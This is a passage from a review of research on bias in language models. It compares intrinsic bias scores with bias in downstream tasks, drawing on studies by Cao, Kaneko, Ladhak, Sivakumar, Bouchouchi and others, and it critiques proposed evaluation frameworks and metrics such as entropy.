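The 24 correlations for toxicity and sentiment ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and 13 of them were negative. The log probability score had a correlation of 0.73 with racial bias in hate speech detection but −0.37 with racial bias in toxicity detection, although the two tasks are closely related. StereoSet's five correlations with stereotyping in generated text ranged from −0.32 to 0.10, and none was statistically significant.

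Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Debiasing isn't enough!*, used seven models of the BERT type, plus three debiased versions of each, which made 28 data points. Their intrinsic measures were StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and AULA, which scores the CrowS-Pairs sentences without blanking out any words. They set these against gender bias in three fine-tuned tasks:

- Bias in Bios, the occupation test described earlier.
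- A sentence similarity task, which checks whether a model rates "A nurse is walking" as closer to a sentence about a woman than to one about a man.
- An inference task, in which a model should recognise that "The accountant ate a bagel" neither implies nor contradicts "The man ate a bagel".

Kendall's coefficient ranged from −0.20 to 0.53 across the nine pairs of measures and was significant for two of them. Kaneko and colleagues then recomputed the intrinsic scores after fine-tuning the models on the task data, which might have been expected to improve agreement. Only three correlations rose, and the maximum fell to 0.38.

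### Intrinsic scores that disagree with one another

An intrinsic score can hardly predict anything if it changes with small details of the test. Delobelle and colleagues examined the effect of the sentence template, the seed words (the lists that stand for groups and attributes) and the choice of vector. To test the templates, they kept the model fixed and drew 20 random subsets of professions, each with ten that people associate with men and ten with women. They computed a SEAT score for every subset with each of 11 templates. If the templates were interchangeable, subsets that scored high with one would score high with the others.

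Many of the correlations between templates were weak, and some were negative. Even the scores for "There is the ___" and "The ___ is there", which contain the same words, did not correlate strongly. The researchers also measured how far each template shifted BERT's probabilities for gendered words compared with "This is the ___", where 0 means no difference. Of the templates meant to be neutral, "That is the ___" differed by only 0.05, but "The ___ is a ___" differed by 0.83. That was more than the 0.72 for "The ___ is a nurse with superior technical skills", which the researchers had included as an example of a loaded sentence.

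The choice of vector also affected the scores. SEAT takes its sentence vector from a marker that BERT places at the start of each text. Scores based on this vector correlated weakly with scores based on the vector of the word itself. The word-based scores were much more consistent across templates. Delobelle and colleagues cite Antoniak and Mimno (2021), who found that the choice of seed words can heavily influence the measured bias.

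Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, found similar disagreement between whole measures. They scored 13 BERT-type models, using the same 60 occupations throughout. The log probability bias score ranked a small ALBERT model as the most biased by a wide margin, while two versions of WEAT ranked it seventh and ninth.

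Delobelle and colleagues also compared intrinsic scores with Bias in Bios and WinoBias, but across only five models. Most correlations with Bias in Bios were negative. They describe this as expected because a higher Bias in Bios score means more bias. But a higher WEAT or CrowS-Pairs score normally means more bias too, so a negative correlation would mean that models with stronger stereotypes had smaller gaps between women and men. One WEAT variant, which uses the vector of the word itself, correlated strongly with Bias in Bios, and they recommend using it alongside a measure based on probabilities. They still advise testing the finished application.

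### Matching the measures

Cao and colleagues suspected that the measures disagreed partly because they measured different things. CEAT, for example, measures whether a group is closer to pleasant or unpleasant words, whereas a toxicity detector detects insults and threats. They therefore replaced CEAT's word lists with 20 toxic words, such as "stupid" and "garbage", and 20 non-toxic ones, such as "respect" and "friend". The table lists the correlations before and after the change.

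| Extrinsic measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detection | −0.12 → 0.04 | −0.06 → 0.08 | 0.28 → 0.42 |
| Hate speech detection | −0.12 → 0.17 | −0.05 → 0.49 | 0.23 → 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21 → 0.91 | 0.41 → 0.41 | 0.19 → 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03 → −0.46 | 0.67 → −0.18 | −0.42 → 0.38 |

Eight of the nine correlations with toxicity measures rose and the ninth stayed the same. The last row is a check, because sentiment was closer to what the original lists measured. If the match between measures matters, the correlations in that row should fall. They fell for gender and race but rose for religion. Many of the new values were still not statistically significant.

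Cao and colleagues next matched the groups that the measures cover. For race, StereoSet covers more than 30 nationalities and ethnic groups, from Norwegian to Ethiopian, while the BOLD scores cover four broad groups, so they recalculated the StereoSet scores for those four alone. StereoSet has no groups named "Asian" or "white", so they used "Japanese" and "Britain" instead. The correlation between the StereoSet scores and one measure of stereotyping in generated text rose from −0.08 to 0.19, and the correlation with another rose from −0.18 to 0.08.

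The text also came from different sources. Crowdworkers wrote StereoSet to provoke stereotypes, while BOLD's openings come from an encyclopedia. When the models continued StereoSet's sentences instead, the correlation for race went from −0.18 to 0.02.

Some of BOLD's openings about religion were themselves toxic or stereotyped, which pushed the continuations in the same direction. Removing the most extreme openings raised the correlation between CEAT and sentiment from −0.42 to 0.11.

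Finally, they looked at experimental settings, which they had held fixed in the main comparison. GPT-2 continued five openings about Islam 100 times each, at two values of temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. At the lower temperature, 4.6 per cent of continuations had negative sentiment, compared with 15.6 per cent at the higher one. Deleting a fifth of the words from other generated texts lowered the share rated negative from 13.6 to 12.2 per cent. If such settings vary between models, researchers could mistake their effects for differences in bias.

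Better matching raised most of the correlations, but often only from slightly negative to about zero. Cao and colleagues report each correction separately, so their results don't show how much all the corrections together would have reduced the disagreement between the measures.

An extrinsic measure can also be faulty. The inference task that Kaneko and colleagues used counts how often a model gives the correct answer, "neutral". In *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference*, Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023) point out that only some wrong answers show bias. A model that infers "The woman is playing tennis" from "The nurse is playing tennis" is applying a stereotype, but one that finds a contradiction between the two sentences is just making a mistake.

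To test the measure, they trained models on data with a fixed number of wrong answers and varied the share that were stereotyped from 0% to 100%. The neutral-only score had a correlation of −0.26 with the planted bias in English and did not change in Japanese. Their own score, which uses all three possible answers, had a correlation of 0.999. The design favours the new score, because the neutral-only score counts every error alike and so cannot respond when the number of errors stays constant. Kaneko and colleagues had also used the difference between sentences about women and men, not the plain count. Even so, the weak correlations for the inference task are poor evidence that the models' stereotypes had no effect.

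### A strong correlation in summarisation

In *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023) found the opposite by following a single association from a pretrained model into a task. They collected Wikipedia biographies of more than nine thousand people from 15 countries and swapped the names. In one example, they changed a French sprinter's name to Naoki Tsukahara. A summariser built on the model BART wrote that he "was born in Tokyo, Japan", which the biography did not say.

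The extrinsic measure was the percentage of summaries that gave the nationality suggested by the name instead of the one in the text. For the intrinsic measure, the researchers gave the pretrained model a sentence such as "Naoki Tsukahara is a citizen of ___" and recorded how often it chose the country associated with the name. Across the 15 countries, Spearman's correlation between the two measures was about 0.8 for both BART and PEGASUS, another summarisation model. When the researchers fine-tuned BART on two other collections of news articles, the correlations were 0.91 and 0.94.

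The errors mainly affected people with Asian names. BART's summaries got the nationality wrong in this way for 27 per cent of them, compared with 3 per cent of people with names from the Americas. Memorised Wikipedia pages do not seem to explain the pattern, because names from another source gave similar results, with error rates of 32 per cent for Vietnam and 2 per cent for France.

Adaptation changed how often the error occurred, but Asian names were still affected most. PEGASUS, which copies longer passages from the source, made the error for under 5 per cent of Asian names. Training only a small set of added weights, instead of the whole of BART, cut the overall rate from 12.9 to 6.7 per cent.

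Ladhak and colleagues did not establish why the models tie Asian names so firmly to one country. They suggest the cause could be stereotyped writing about Asian people in the training text, the fact that languages such as Japanese and Vietnamese are spoken mainly in one country, or spellings that make some names easier to recognise. The intrinsic score is a useful warning in any of these cases, but it measures stereotyping in the ordinary sense only if the first explanation is correct.

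### Why there might be no link

Cabello and colleagues argue that there was no reason to expect a correlation. They distinguish association bias, which concerns how a model encodes words for a group, from empirical fairness, which they define as equal performance for the people in each group. Testing fairness in this sense requires text written by women and men rather than text about them. WinoBias consists of text about women and men, so Cabello and colleagues do not count the result of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues as evidence about fairness.

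One thought experiment has four groups of people, who live in the north, east, west and south. Everyone uses one negative, one positive and one neutral word. Each group also uses the name of one other group as an insult. For example, southerners use "northern" as an insult, and northerners never say it. A program that learns to classify sentiment from this data will associate "northern" with negativity.

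Now suppose that a developer removes the association to make the program fairer to northerners. Their own texts don't contain the word, so the program performs exactly as well for them as before. Southerners, however, use it a quarter of the time. If the program now guesses evenly between negative, positive and neutral whenever it meets "northern", its accuracy on their words falls from 100 to about 83 per cent. (A program that guessed the most common label would still be right, because half of all words in this world are negative. Northerners would gain nothing either way.)

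Debiasing a group's name would help its members only if they used the name more often than other people or in a different way. Cabello and colleagues call the idea that they do the in-group affinity assumption, and collect evidence against it. For example, the names of male pop stars are among the best clues that a user of Chinese social media is a young woman. Reclaimed slurs are an exception, but the researchers consider them too rare to explain the performance differences between groups.

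They then compared the three intrinsic measures with a fill-in-the-blank test, which checks how often a model's guess matches the word chosen by women or by men. They report only the sign of each correlation and conclude that bias and fairness are unrelated. The sizes can be calculated from the scores they publish for the 13 models. Ignoring the direction of the log probability score, five of the six correlations lie between −0.15 and 0.19. The sixth, between one version of WEAT and one version of the gender gap, is about 0.61, with more biased models showing larger gaps. One such value among six could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't fit well with a claim of complete independence.

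The argument is also narrower than its conclusion suggests, because it applies only when the people being assessed write the text that the model processes. In the loan example, the bank writes the description of the applicant and may use the word "woman" even if she never would. An association between women and debt could then lower her score directly.

The measures can also disagree because fine-tuning adds bias of its own. Kaneko and colleagues saved checkpoints every 500 steps while they fine-tuned two models and their debiased versions. Extrinsic bias rose during training on all three tasks, even in the debiased versions. The models could have learned this bias from the task data. In the natural language inference data, for instance, masculine words outnumbered feminine ones by about 140,000 to 56,000. Labels can also be biased, for example when an annotator marks a sentence about a nurse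 as implying one about a woman.

### Which explanation fits the results

Relearning during fine-tuning cannot explain all of the weak correlations. Cao and colleagues measured bias in text generation and Cabello and colleagues used a fill-in-the-blank test, both on pretrained models without fine-tuning, and the scores still mostly disagreed. Mismatched or unstable measures are the more likely cause in those cases. By contrast, Ladhak and colleagues used the same names and the same association in both measurements and found a positive correlation, as have later studies with shared test items.

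Mismatch between the measures does not explain everything either. In the study by Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, the pronoun task matched WEAT most closely, since both rely on words about careers, but the two correlated only for word2vec. They suggest that fastText is less predictable because it builds each word's vector partly from fragments of the word, so changing "child" also affects "childish". Kaneko and colleagues' checkpoint results suggest that the link really does weaken, because they follow one extrinsic measure through training and do not depend on its agreement with an intrinsic one. Experiments that alter a model before fine-tuning, such as those of Steed and colleagues, test this more directly.

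Each explanation may hold for part of the evidence, with poor matching hiding a link between the measures and fine-tuning also weakening it. After Cao and colleagues matched the notion of bias, CEAT's correlations with toxicity were between 0.41 and 0.91 for text that the models generated without fine-tuning, but between 0.04 and 0.49 for the fine-tuned detectors. This is the pattern one would expect if both explanations were true, but it is only a hint because one set had 12 models and the other had 19.

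The studies also measured different things. Most treated each model, or each version of a model, as a data point, and so tested whether an intrinsic score can identify the less biased model. In Ladhak and colleagues' study, each data point was a country, and the correlation showed which groups a given model would treat worst. A bank could reliably learn this without learning which model is less biased. For example, an early test might show that applicants with Vietnamese names are most at risk, but not how large the effect will be. BART and PEGASUS had similar correlations, but their error rates for Asian names differed by a factor of about six.

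Most of these were small BERT-type models, and the largest had 2.7 billion parameters. Apart from the Spanish tweets and the work on race, religion and nationality, the evidence concerns binary gender in English. None of the studies tested an instruction-tuned assistant. The best-supported explanation for the disagreement is that models relearn bias from task data, but this would not apply in the same way to a bank that only prompts its model.

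## Proposals for one framework covering every stage

If intrinsic and extrinsic scores disagree partly because researchers compare unlike measures, one remedy is to use the same method at every stage. *Advancing Fairness in Generative AI Through Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Evaluation* (Arzaghi, 2025) proposes a framework that does this for models such as GPT and Llama, with credit approval and healthcare among the intended uses. It is a three-page research plan with no results, published in October 2025 in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI and ethics.

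### Arzaghi's research plan

The plan consists of a survey, an evaluation framework and a mitigation framework. The survey would involve new experiments on how intrinsic and extrinsic bias relate under different kinds of adaptation. Arzaghi lists full fine-tuning; low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights; reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of preference optimisation; and retrieval, the only one that leaves the model itself unchanged.

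The survey would test whether reducing intrinsic bias makes decisions fairer, and whether this depends on changing the model's weights. Arzaghi hopes to resolve a contradiction in the literature. Jin and colleagues reported in 2020 that reducing intrinsic bias can reduce extrinsic bias, while Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no reliable correlation between the two. Both studies used older models and few applications. The new tests would use text versions of German Credit, a diabetes dataset and Adult, a set of census records for predicting income.

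Arzaghi proposes using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to reduce bias. Feedback on generated text would change the language model itself. For a task such as loan approval, feedback might change only the classifier that makes the prediction, or both the classifier and the language model. However, a person who judges loan decisions one at a time may find each one reasonable and never notice that the model approves fewer women. In later experiments, Arzaghi and colleagues used a different method to reduce bias.

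### How the evaluation would work

The evaluation framework would use one procedure for both kinds of bias. It would turn sentences about demographic groups into vectors, cluster the vectors, and use entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread, to check whether some attributes are disproportionately associated with some groups.

The sentences would come from an existing dataset. Arzaghi, Carichon and Farnadi (2024), in *Understanding Intrinsic Socioeconomic Biases in Large Language Models*, wrote 50 sentence templates about money with the help of ChatGPT and varied the wording to make 843. They then inserted terms for gender, marital status, race and religion, which produced 956,805 sentences. Each has a blank, as in "In the property market, Asian people are often seen as ___", and the model chooses among nine words for poverty and nine for wealth. Their own measure, the Poverty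 Association Ratio, needs no clusters:

PAR = P(poor) / ( P(poor) + P(rich) )

A value of 0.5 means no preference. The researchers also inserted neutral terms such as "people" to check whether a model prefers "poor" regardless of the group.

Clustering sorts items into groups without labels. Gonen and Goldberg had already used it to detect bias with k-means, an algorithm that groups fixed vectors by distance. Arzaghi instead proposes contrastive clustering, in which a neural network learns the vectors and the clusters together. Li, Hu and colleagues developed this method for images in *Contrastive Clustering* (2020).

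The method starts by making two altered versions of each picture, for instance one cropped and one in grey. Training moves the vectors of these two versions closer together and pushes them away from the vectors of other pictures. In a batch of 256 pictures there are 512 versions, so each version has one match and 510 non-matches.

The network also produces a table of probabilities that each picture belongs to each cluster, with a row for every picture and a column for every cluster. Training makes each column similar for the two sets of altered pictures and different from the other columns. A picture of a dog should then be assigned to the same cluster whether it is cropped or grey. The researcher sets the number of clusters in advance, and an extra term in the training objective favours clusters of similar size, because otherwise the network could put nearly every picture into one.

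Even on pictures, the clusters only partly matched the categories that people recognise. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in ten categories, the normalised mutual information between the clusters and the true categories was 0.705, where 1 is a perfect match. On CIFAR-100, with 20 broader categories, it was 0.431.

Blurring doesn't work on sentences, so they need a different alteration. *Pseudo-Label Enhanced Prototypical Contrastive Learning for Uniformed Intent Discovery* (2024), which sorts text by what the writer wants, uses dropout, which means processing the same sentence again with different parts of the network randomly switched off. Replacing "women" with "men" would be a poor choice for a bias test, because training would teach the network to represent the two sentences similarly and ignore the difference the researcher wants to measure.

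Arzaghi describes the whole procedure in a few sentences, which leave most of these choices open.

| Step | Specified in the proposal | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Collect text | The 2024 dataset, plus tasks such as loan approval | How loan decisions enter the clusters |
| Compute vectors | Embeddings from the language model | Which layer, and whether to use word or sentence vectors |
| Form clusters | Contrastive clustering into demographic groups | How to alter sentences, how many clusters to use, and whether training changes the language model |
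| Compute entropy | Uncertainty across clusters | Which shares to use, and what value counts as fair |

The last choice under clustering matters because training could change the language model being tested. Training only added layers would avoid this, but the clusters would then partly reflect what those layers had learned. Either way, the method needs internal vectors, which rules out most commercial models, including recent versions of GPT.

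### A worked example of entropy

The calculation below is a reconstruction, because the proposal gives no formula. Suppose that a model has filled the blanks in equal numbers of sentences about women and men, and that one cluster consists mainly of sentences about poverty. If p is the share of that cluster's sentences that are about women, its entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

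A cluster split evenly between two groups has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two groups. If 90 per cent of the sentences are about women, the entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. A cluster entirely about women has an entropy of 0.

For loans, the approved applicants could be treated as the cluster. In the earlier example, the bank approved 60 of 100 women and 70 of 100 men. Women make up 46 per cent of the approvals, which gives an entropy of 0.996 bits. This puts the loan decisions on the same scale from 0 to 1 as the fill-in-the-blank test, which none of the measures in the earlier comparison of stages did.

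Even on a shared scale, the scores are hard to interpret. A cluster that is 90 per cent men also scores 0.47, so entropy cannot show which group a model associates with poverty. Entropy also changes little with moderate imbalances. A gap of ten percentage points in approval rates could matter a great deal to applicants, yet it lowers the entropy by only 0.004 bits.

The score also depends on who applies. If 80 men and 20 women apply and the bank approves everyone, the approved group has an entropy of 0.72 bits, although the bank has treated women and men alike. A researcher could correct for this by subtracting the approved group's entropy from that of all applicants, which gives 0 here. The result still wouldn't show the direction of any remaining imbalance, so the researcher would also need to report the share of women.

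A skewed cluster may reflect a topic rather than a stereotype. For example, sentences about maternity pay mostly mention women, and a network could reasonably group them together. The dataset from 2024 reduces this problem because each template appears with every group. Loan records lack this balance, since the women and men who apply may have different jobs and incomes. With matched templates, the network could still sort the sentences perfectly by gender just because "women" and "men" are different words. Every cluster would then have an entropy of 0, even if the model associated both groups equally with poverty.

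Researchers can check what a cluster contains by extracting its most characteristic words. *Social Bias Probing* (2023) did this after clustering about 9,100 stereotypes by their sentence vectors, and had GPT-4 name each cluster. Its algorithm left 43 per cent of the stereotypes outside the 15 clusters. Contrastive clustering assigns every item to a cluster, so it could leave unclear how many sentences fit none of the clusters.

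Measures of association are a simpler way to get a common scale. Dusi's doctoral thesis, *Analysis and Detection of Social Biases in Deep Neural Language Models*, tests whether a model's vectors for a protected attribute, such as gender, can predict a stereotyped one. It uses Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. For the 60 and 70 approvals, Cramér's V is about 0.10, which shows the gap much more clearly than entropy does. Like entropy, it doesn't show which group is favored.

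"Entropy" is also used in another sense in this field. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) varies the gender in a prompt and compares the information content of the answers. High entropy there means a varied vocabulary. A low score would indicate repetitive text, whereas in the reconstruction above it indicates a cluster dominated by one group.

Arzaghi promised to release the evaluation framework as open-source code, but there is no sign of a release. The publications page of Arzaghi's website lists only the 2024 paper. Arzaghi and colleagues published code for reducing bias with their later experiments, which measure bias with probability gaps and group fairness measures instead of clustering and entropy. Whether the proposed evaluation is useful is therefore still untested.

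### A grid of stages and signals

A framework can also organise existing measures without putting them on one scale. *A Two-Axis Framework for Comparing Bias Metrics in Encoder-Only Language Models*, Hosseinpour's master's thesis from April 2026, classifies each measure by the checkpoint it applies to (before or after fine-tuning) and the signal it uses (embeddings, probabilities or outputs). Encoder-only models, such as BERT, turn text into vectors and are mostly used for classification rather than generating text.

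Hosseinpour tested seven of these models on detecting toxic comments, comparing comments that mention men with comments that mention women. The results therefore concern how a system treats text about people, not text by them. The measures fit into the grid as follows.

| Signal | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | CEAT | CEAT |
| Probabilities | StereoSet stereotype score | Gaps in how well the model ranks toxic comments above harmless ones |
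| Outputs | None | Gap in false-positive rates |

Hosseinpour compared the measures using Spearman's correlation, which does not require scores to share a scale, and used absolute values where the size of a gap mattered more than its direction.

The thesis reports that, after fine-tuning, two of the ranking gaps agree strongly with the gap in false-positive rates. One of these ranking gaps compares harmless comments that mention a group with toxic comments that do not. A model that gives the harmless comments high toxicity scores ranks them badly and will also tend to flag them wrongly. Some agreement is therefore likely by construction, since both measures use the same toxicity scores and differ mainly in whether they apply a cut-off.

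CEAT-6, which tests whether names are closer to words about careers or family, also correlated with the false-positive gap when Hosseinpour computed it after fine-tuning. This result is more informative because the two measures use different signals. But with seven models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and CEAT-6 was one of three versions of CEAT in the study.

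The agreements Hosseinpour highlights are all between measures of fine-tuned models. They suggest that a developer could use one score from a fine-tuned model in place of another, but not that a score from the pretrained model predicts unfairness later. All seven models were more likely to label harmless comments as toxic if the comments mentioned men rather than women. A test designed only to find harm to women could have missed this.

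The grid also shows where one label covers two different measures. Before fine-tuning, "probability" means the probability the model assigns to a stereotyped text, and afterwards it means the probability that a comment is toxic. A comparison along that row therefore changes both the stage and the quantity being measured. Other researchers avoid this by using the same prompts for internal and output measures.

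### Lists of sources of bias

Other frameworks start from the causes of bias. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, identify six sources of harm, which the bank's loan system can illustrate:

- **Historical bias** exists in the world before anyone collects data, as when past discrimination left women with less credit.
- **Representation bias** arises when the data contain too few examples of some people.
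- **Measurement bias** comes from poor substitutes for the quantity of interest, such as a loan officer's rating in place of actual repayment.
- **Aggregation bias** results from applying one model to groups for whom the same facts mean different things.
- **Evaluation bias** occurs when the test data or the chosen score do not match the intended use.
- **Deployment bias** appears when people use a system in unsuitable ways, for example when staff treat a rough risk score as a final decision.

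Suresh and Guttag expanded the list to seven sources in 2021. They separate the sources because each needs a different remedy. They imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds pictures of women to the training data, and the detector improves. A colleague tries the same with a system that rates job candidates, but nothing changes, because its training labels are human ratings that already favour men. Both systems perform worse for women, but an output score alone would not show that they need different fixes.

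*Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), Special Publication 1270 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers systemic and human biases as well as computational ones. NIST describes systemic biases as the result of institutions that disadvantage certain groups. Human biases include the ways people fill in missing information, such as assuming someone is more likely to be a crime suspect because of where they live. NIST also argues that defining bias statistically, as a systematic departure from the truth, does not cover all the risks.

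Dusi's thesis applies a similar approach to language models alone and sorts the origins of bias into training data, the training process, the model's internal structure and its size. A bank can use such lists to decide where to look for bias, but they provide no common measure of whether bias grew between two stages.

They do identify problems that a common measure could miss. Suppose the bank's staff recorded women who paid late as "bad" customers but excused men who did the same. A model that reproduced those records perfectly would have an equalized odds difference of 0, because the measure counts only departures from the records as errors. To find the bias, someone would have to examine how the staff assigned the labels.

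## Measuring representations and outputs with the same test items

If mismatched measures hid the link between intrinsic and extrinsic bias, using the same test items for both should reveal it. Sivakumar and colleagues applied one score to the same sentences before and after prompting. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's internal vectors for a set of short prompts with the text it wrote in reply. Both studies found strong correlations, unlike most of the early studies.

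### One score before and after prompting

The main experiment by Sivakumar and colleagues used WinoBias, the pronoun test described earlier. It has 3,160 sentences, half with a male pronoun and half with a female one. In half the sentences, grammar determines which of the two people the pronoun refers to, as in "The mechanic called the nurse and thanked her". In the other half, such as the sentence about the janitor and the accountant, grammar allows either reading, and the researchers treat these sentences as ambiguous.

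The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For the intrinsic score, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the two occupations when continuing a text. For the extrinsic score, the model answered a multiple-choice question. The prompt contained either instructions alone (zero-shot) or instructions and three solved cases (few-shot).

Both scores use the same formula, which the researchers call selection bias. For an occupation o, it is

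selection bias(o) = P(model picks o | male pronoun) − P(model picks o | female pronoun)

Suppose a model picks the mechanic in 80 per cent of the sentences with a male pronoun and in 30 per cent of those with a female one. The selection bias for mechanics is then +50 percentage points. To get a score for the whole model, the researchers average the absolute values over all 40 occupations, so that biases in opposite directions do not cancel out.

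The test for bias transfer compared each occupation's intrinsic score with its score after prompting. Pearson's correlation was at least 0.94 for every model, whether or not the prompt included solved cases. Each prompted test was run with five random seeds, giving 200 data points per model. The intrinsic test has no random element, so each of its 40 values appears five times. The 200 points are therefore not independent, but a correlation of 0.94 across 40 occupations is still far higher than would be expected by chance.

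The size of the bias changed much more than its pattern across occupations. The table gives the average selection bias in percentage points for two models. It omits Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B because their published zero-shot results are identical in every column, which suggests a copying error.

| Model | Sentences | Intrinsic | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Ambiguous | 38.4 | 17.1 | 19.6 |
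| Llama 3 70B | Unambiguous | 5.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | All | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Falcon 40B | Ambiguous | 39.7 | 45.4 | 38.8 |
| Falcon 40B | Unambiguous | 19.2 | 11.0 | 15.4 |
| Falcon 40B | All | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 |

Zero-shot prompting more than halved the bias of Llama 3 70B but hardly changed Falcon's overall score. Falcon became more biased on ambiguous sentences and less biased on unambiguous ones, and the two changes nearly cancelled out. On unambiguous sentences, the score also depends on how accurately a model identifies the right person. A model that always did so would score close to 0, whatever associations it had learned. Falcon's accuracy on these sentences rose from 87 to 93 per cent with zero-shot prompting, which may explain part of the fall in its bias on them.

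Results from other prompts show that the correlation is a poor measure of the size of the bias. These prompts gave Llama 3 8B between 20 and 100 solved cases and varied in how stereotypical those cases were. The model's average bias ranged from 15 to 31 points, but the correlation with its intrinsic scores never fell below 0.90. In the least biased condition, the bias for many occupations reversed direction on unambiguous sentences. Pearson's coefficient can stay high despite such reversals because adding the same amount to every score does not change the coefficient.

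Attempts to remove bias through the prompt gave similar results. One method replaces identity terms with neutral placeholders, then asks the question again with the original terms. It cut Falcon's bias from 28.2 to 18.0 points, but the correlation remained 0.93 and accuracy fell to 77 per cent. Another prompt asserted the reverse of common stereotypes. The correlation for Llama 3 70B became −0.80, but its average bias rose from 9.9 to 29.0 points because the model now favoured the opposite gender for many occupations.

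Strong correlations within each model also do not show which model is the least biased. Llama 3 8B had the highest intrinsic bias of the four, at 36.9 points, so a developer choosing by intrinsic scores would have ranked it last, but its bias after few-shot prompting was the second lowest, at 25.7. Llama 3 70B was the least biased on both tests.

### Other groups and other versions of the models

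Sivakumar and colleagues also tested Llama 3 8B on BBQ-lite questions whose text gives the answer. They scored bias differently here, by taking all the times the model picks a given group and calculating the share that answer a negative question, such as who was rude. A share of 0.5 means no bias. The table lists the correlations between intrinsic and prompted scores.

| Characteristic | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
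|---|---|---|
| Socio-economic status | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Age | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Physical appearance | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Religion | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Nationality | 0.42 | 0.66 |

The researchers suggest that the differences could reflect how much training text covers each group, or the norms and stereotypes attached to it. The number of groups in each category may also matter. Age has only two groups, old and not old, and each group's intrinsic score is the same across all five seeds. If the prompted scores differ consistently between the two groups, the correlation must be close to 1 or −1. It would be positive half the time by chance, so the figure of 0.98 for age is weaker evidence than it looks. A lower figure for a category with many groups could be more informative.

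To separate the effect of prompting from that of instruction tuning, they repeated the WinoBias test on versions of Mistral 7B and Falcon 40B without instruction tuning, and the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.98. Each model's intrinsic scores followed almost the same pattern across occupations with and without instruction tuning, with a correlation of 0.99 for Mistral and 0.98 for Falcon. Average bias was lower in the tuned versions, at 34.1 points instead of 40.9 for Mistral and 29.5 instead of 30.9 for Falcon.

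The researchers also ran an exploratory test in Mistral 7B on attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Replacing the output of the ten most biased heads, out of 1,024, with their average values reduced intrinsic bias from 34 to 27 points. Replacing twenty reduced it only to 31. The researchers measured only intrinsic bias in this test, so the effect on answers to prompts is unknown.

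Both scores in this design also come from the model's choice between two occupations. They show that two ways of asking a question reveal similar biases, but they do not measure the model's representations.

### Internal vectors and completions from the same prompts

Bouchouchi and colleagues measured representations directly, using six topics. Two carry gender stereotypes: professions (14 items, such as nurse and electrician) and sports (16 items, such as boxing and gymnastics). The other four (months, languages, diseases and colours) served as controls because they should show little gender bias. Each item appears in sentences about six people of unstated gender, for example "My friend is a nurse" or "A person I met loves boxing".

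Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma, each with seven or eight billion parameters, continued every prompt ten times. This gave 60 completions per item. A larger Llama model labelled each completion as female, male or neutral, using explicit clues such as pronouns. The output score for an item e is

bias(e) = (female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

The score runs from −1 to 1. If 54 of the 60 completions about electricians are male and the other six are neutral, the score is −0.90.

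Some models may favour one gender for everyone. To separate this habit from stereotypes about particular jobs, the polarisation score measures how far the items in a topic lie from their own average, μ:

polarisation = mean of |bias(e) − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

Polarisation runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the only professions are nurse, with a score of 0.8, and electrician, with a score of −0.6. The average is 0.1, each profession is 0.7 away from it, and the polarisation is 0.7/1.1, or about 0.64. A model that described every nurse and every electrician as a man would have a polarisation of 0. Polarisation alone would make such a model look unbiased, so readers also need the average.

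The researchers used the vector of the prompt's last token as the internal measure. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector. By the later layers, the last token's vector can carry information from the whole prompt.

They also estimated a gender direction at each layer. They took pairs such as "woman" and "man" or "she" and "he" and averaged the differences between their vectors. They then gave less weight to dimensions on which the pairs differed inconsistently, and scaled the result to length 1. The latent score of an item is its average projection onto this direction:

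s(e) = mean of h(p, e) · g, over the six people p

Here h(p, e) is the vector for the prompt about person p and item e, and g is the gender direction. A positive score means the item lies towards the female side.

If a model separates professions by gender, the professions' latent scores should be widely spread. The researchers measured spread as the standard deviation of the scores divided by the average vector length, because vectors tend to be longer in later layers. Any direction would produce some spread, so they repeated the calculation with 200 random directions at each layer and took the middle 95 per cent of the results as a baseline. Professions and sports exceeded this baseline, while the control topics mostly did not.

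This baseline shows that the gender direction matters more than an arbitrary direction, but it doesn't rule out another meaningful one. For example, a direction for manual work might sort many of the professions in a similar way, since electricians, butchers and firefighters do manual work and secretaries, librarians and editors mostly do not.

### From correlation to ablation

Bouchouchi and colleagues then calculated Spearman's correlation between the latent and output scores at every layer. The correlation was high from the earliest layers for professions and sports, but weak and without a clear pattern for the controls. The professions whose vectors lay furthest towards the female side were also those whose members the model most often described as women.

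A correlation could arise even if the model never used the gender direction when writing. The researchers tested this by ablation, which means removing something from the model and observing what changes. During generation, they replaced the vector of every token at every layer with

new h = h − (h · g) g

The ablation sets the vector's projection onto the gender direction to 0 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. In Llama, this reduced the polarisation of professions from 0.44 to 0.08. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because changing the representation also changed the outputs.

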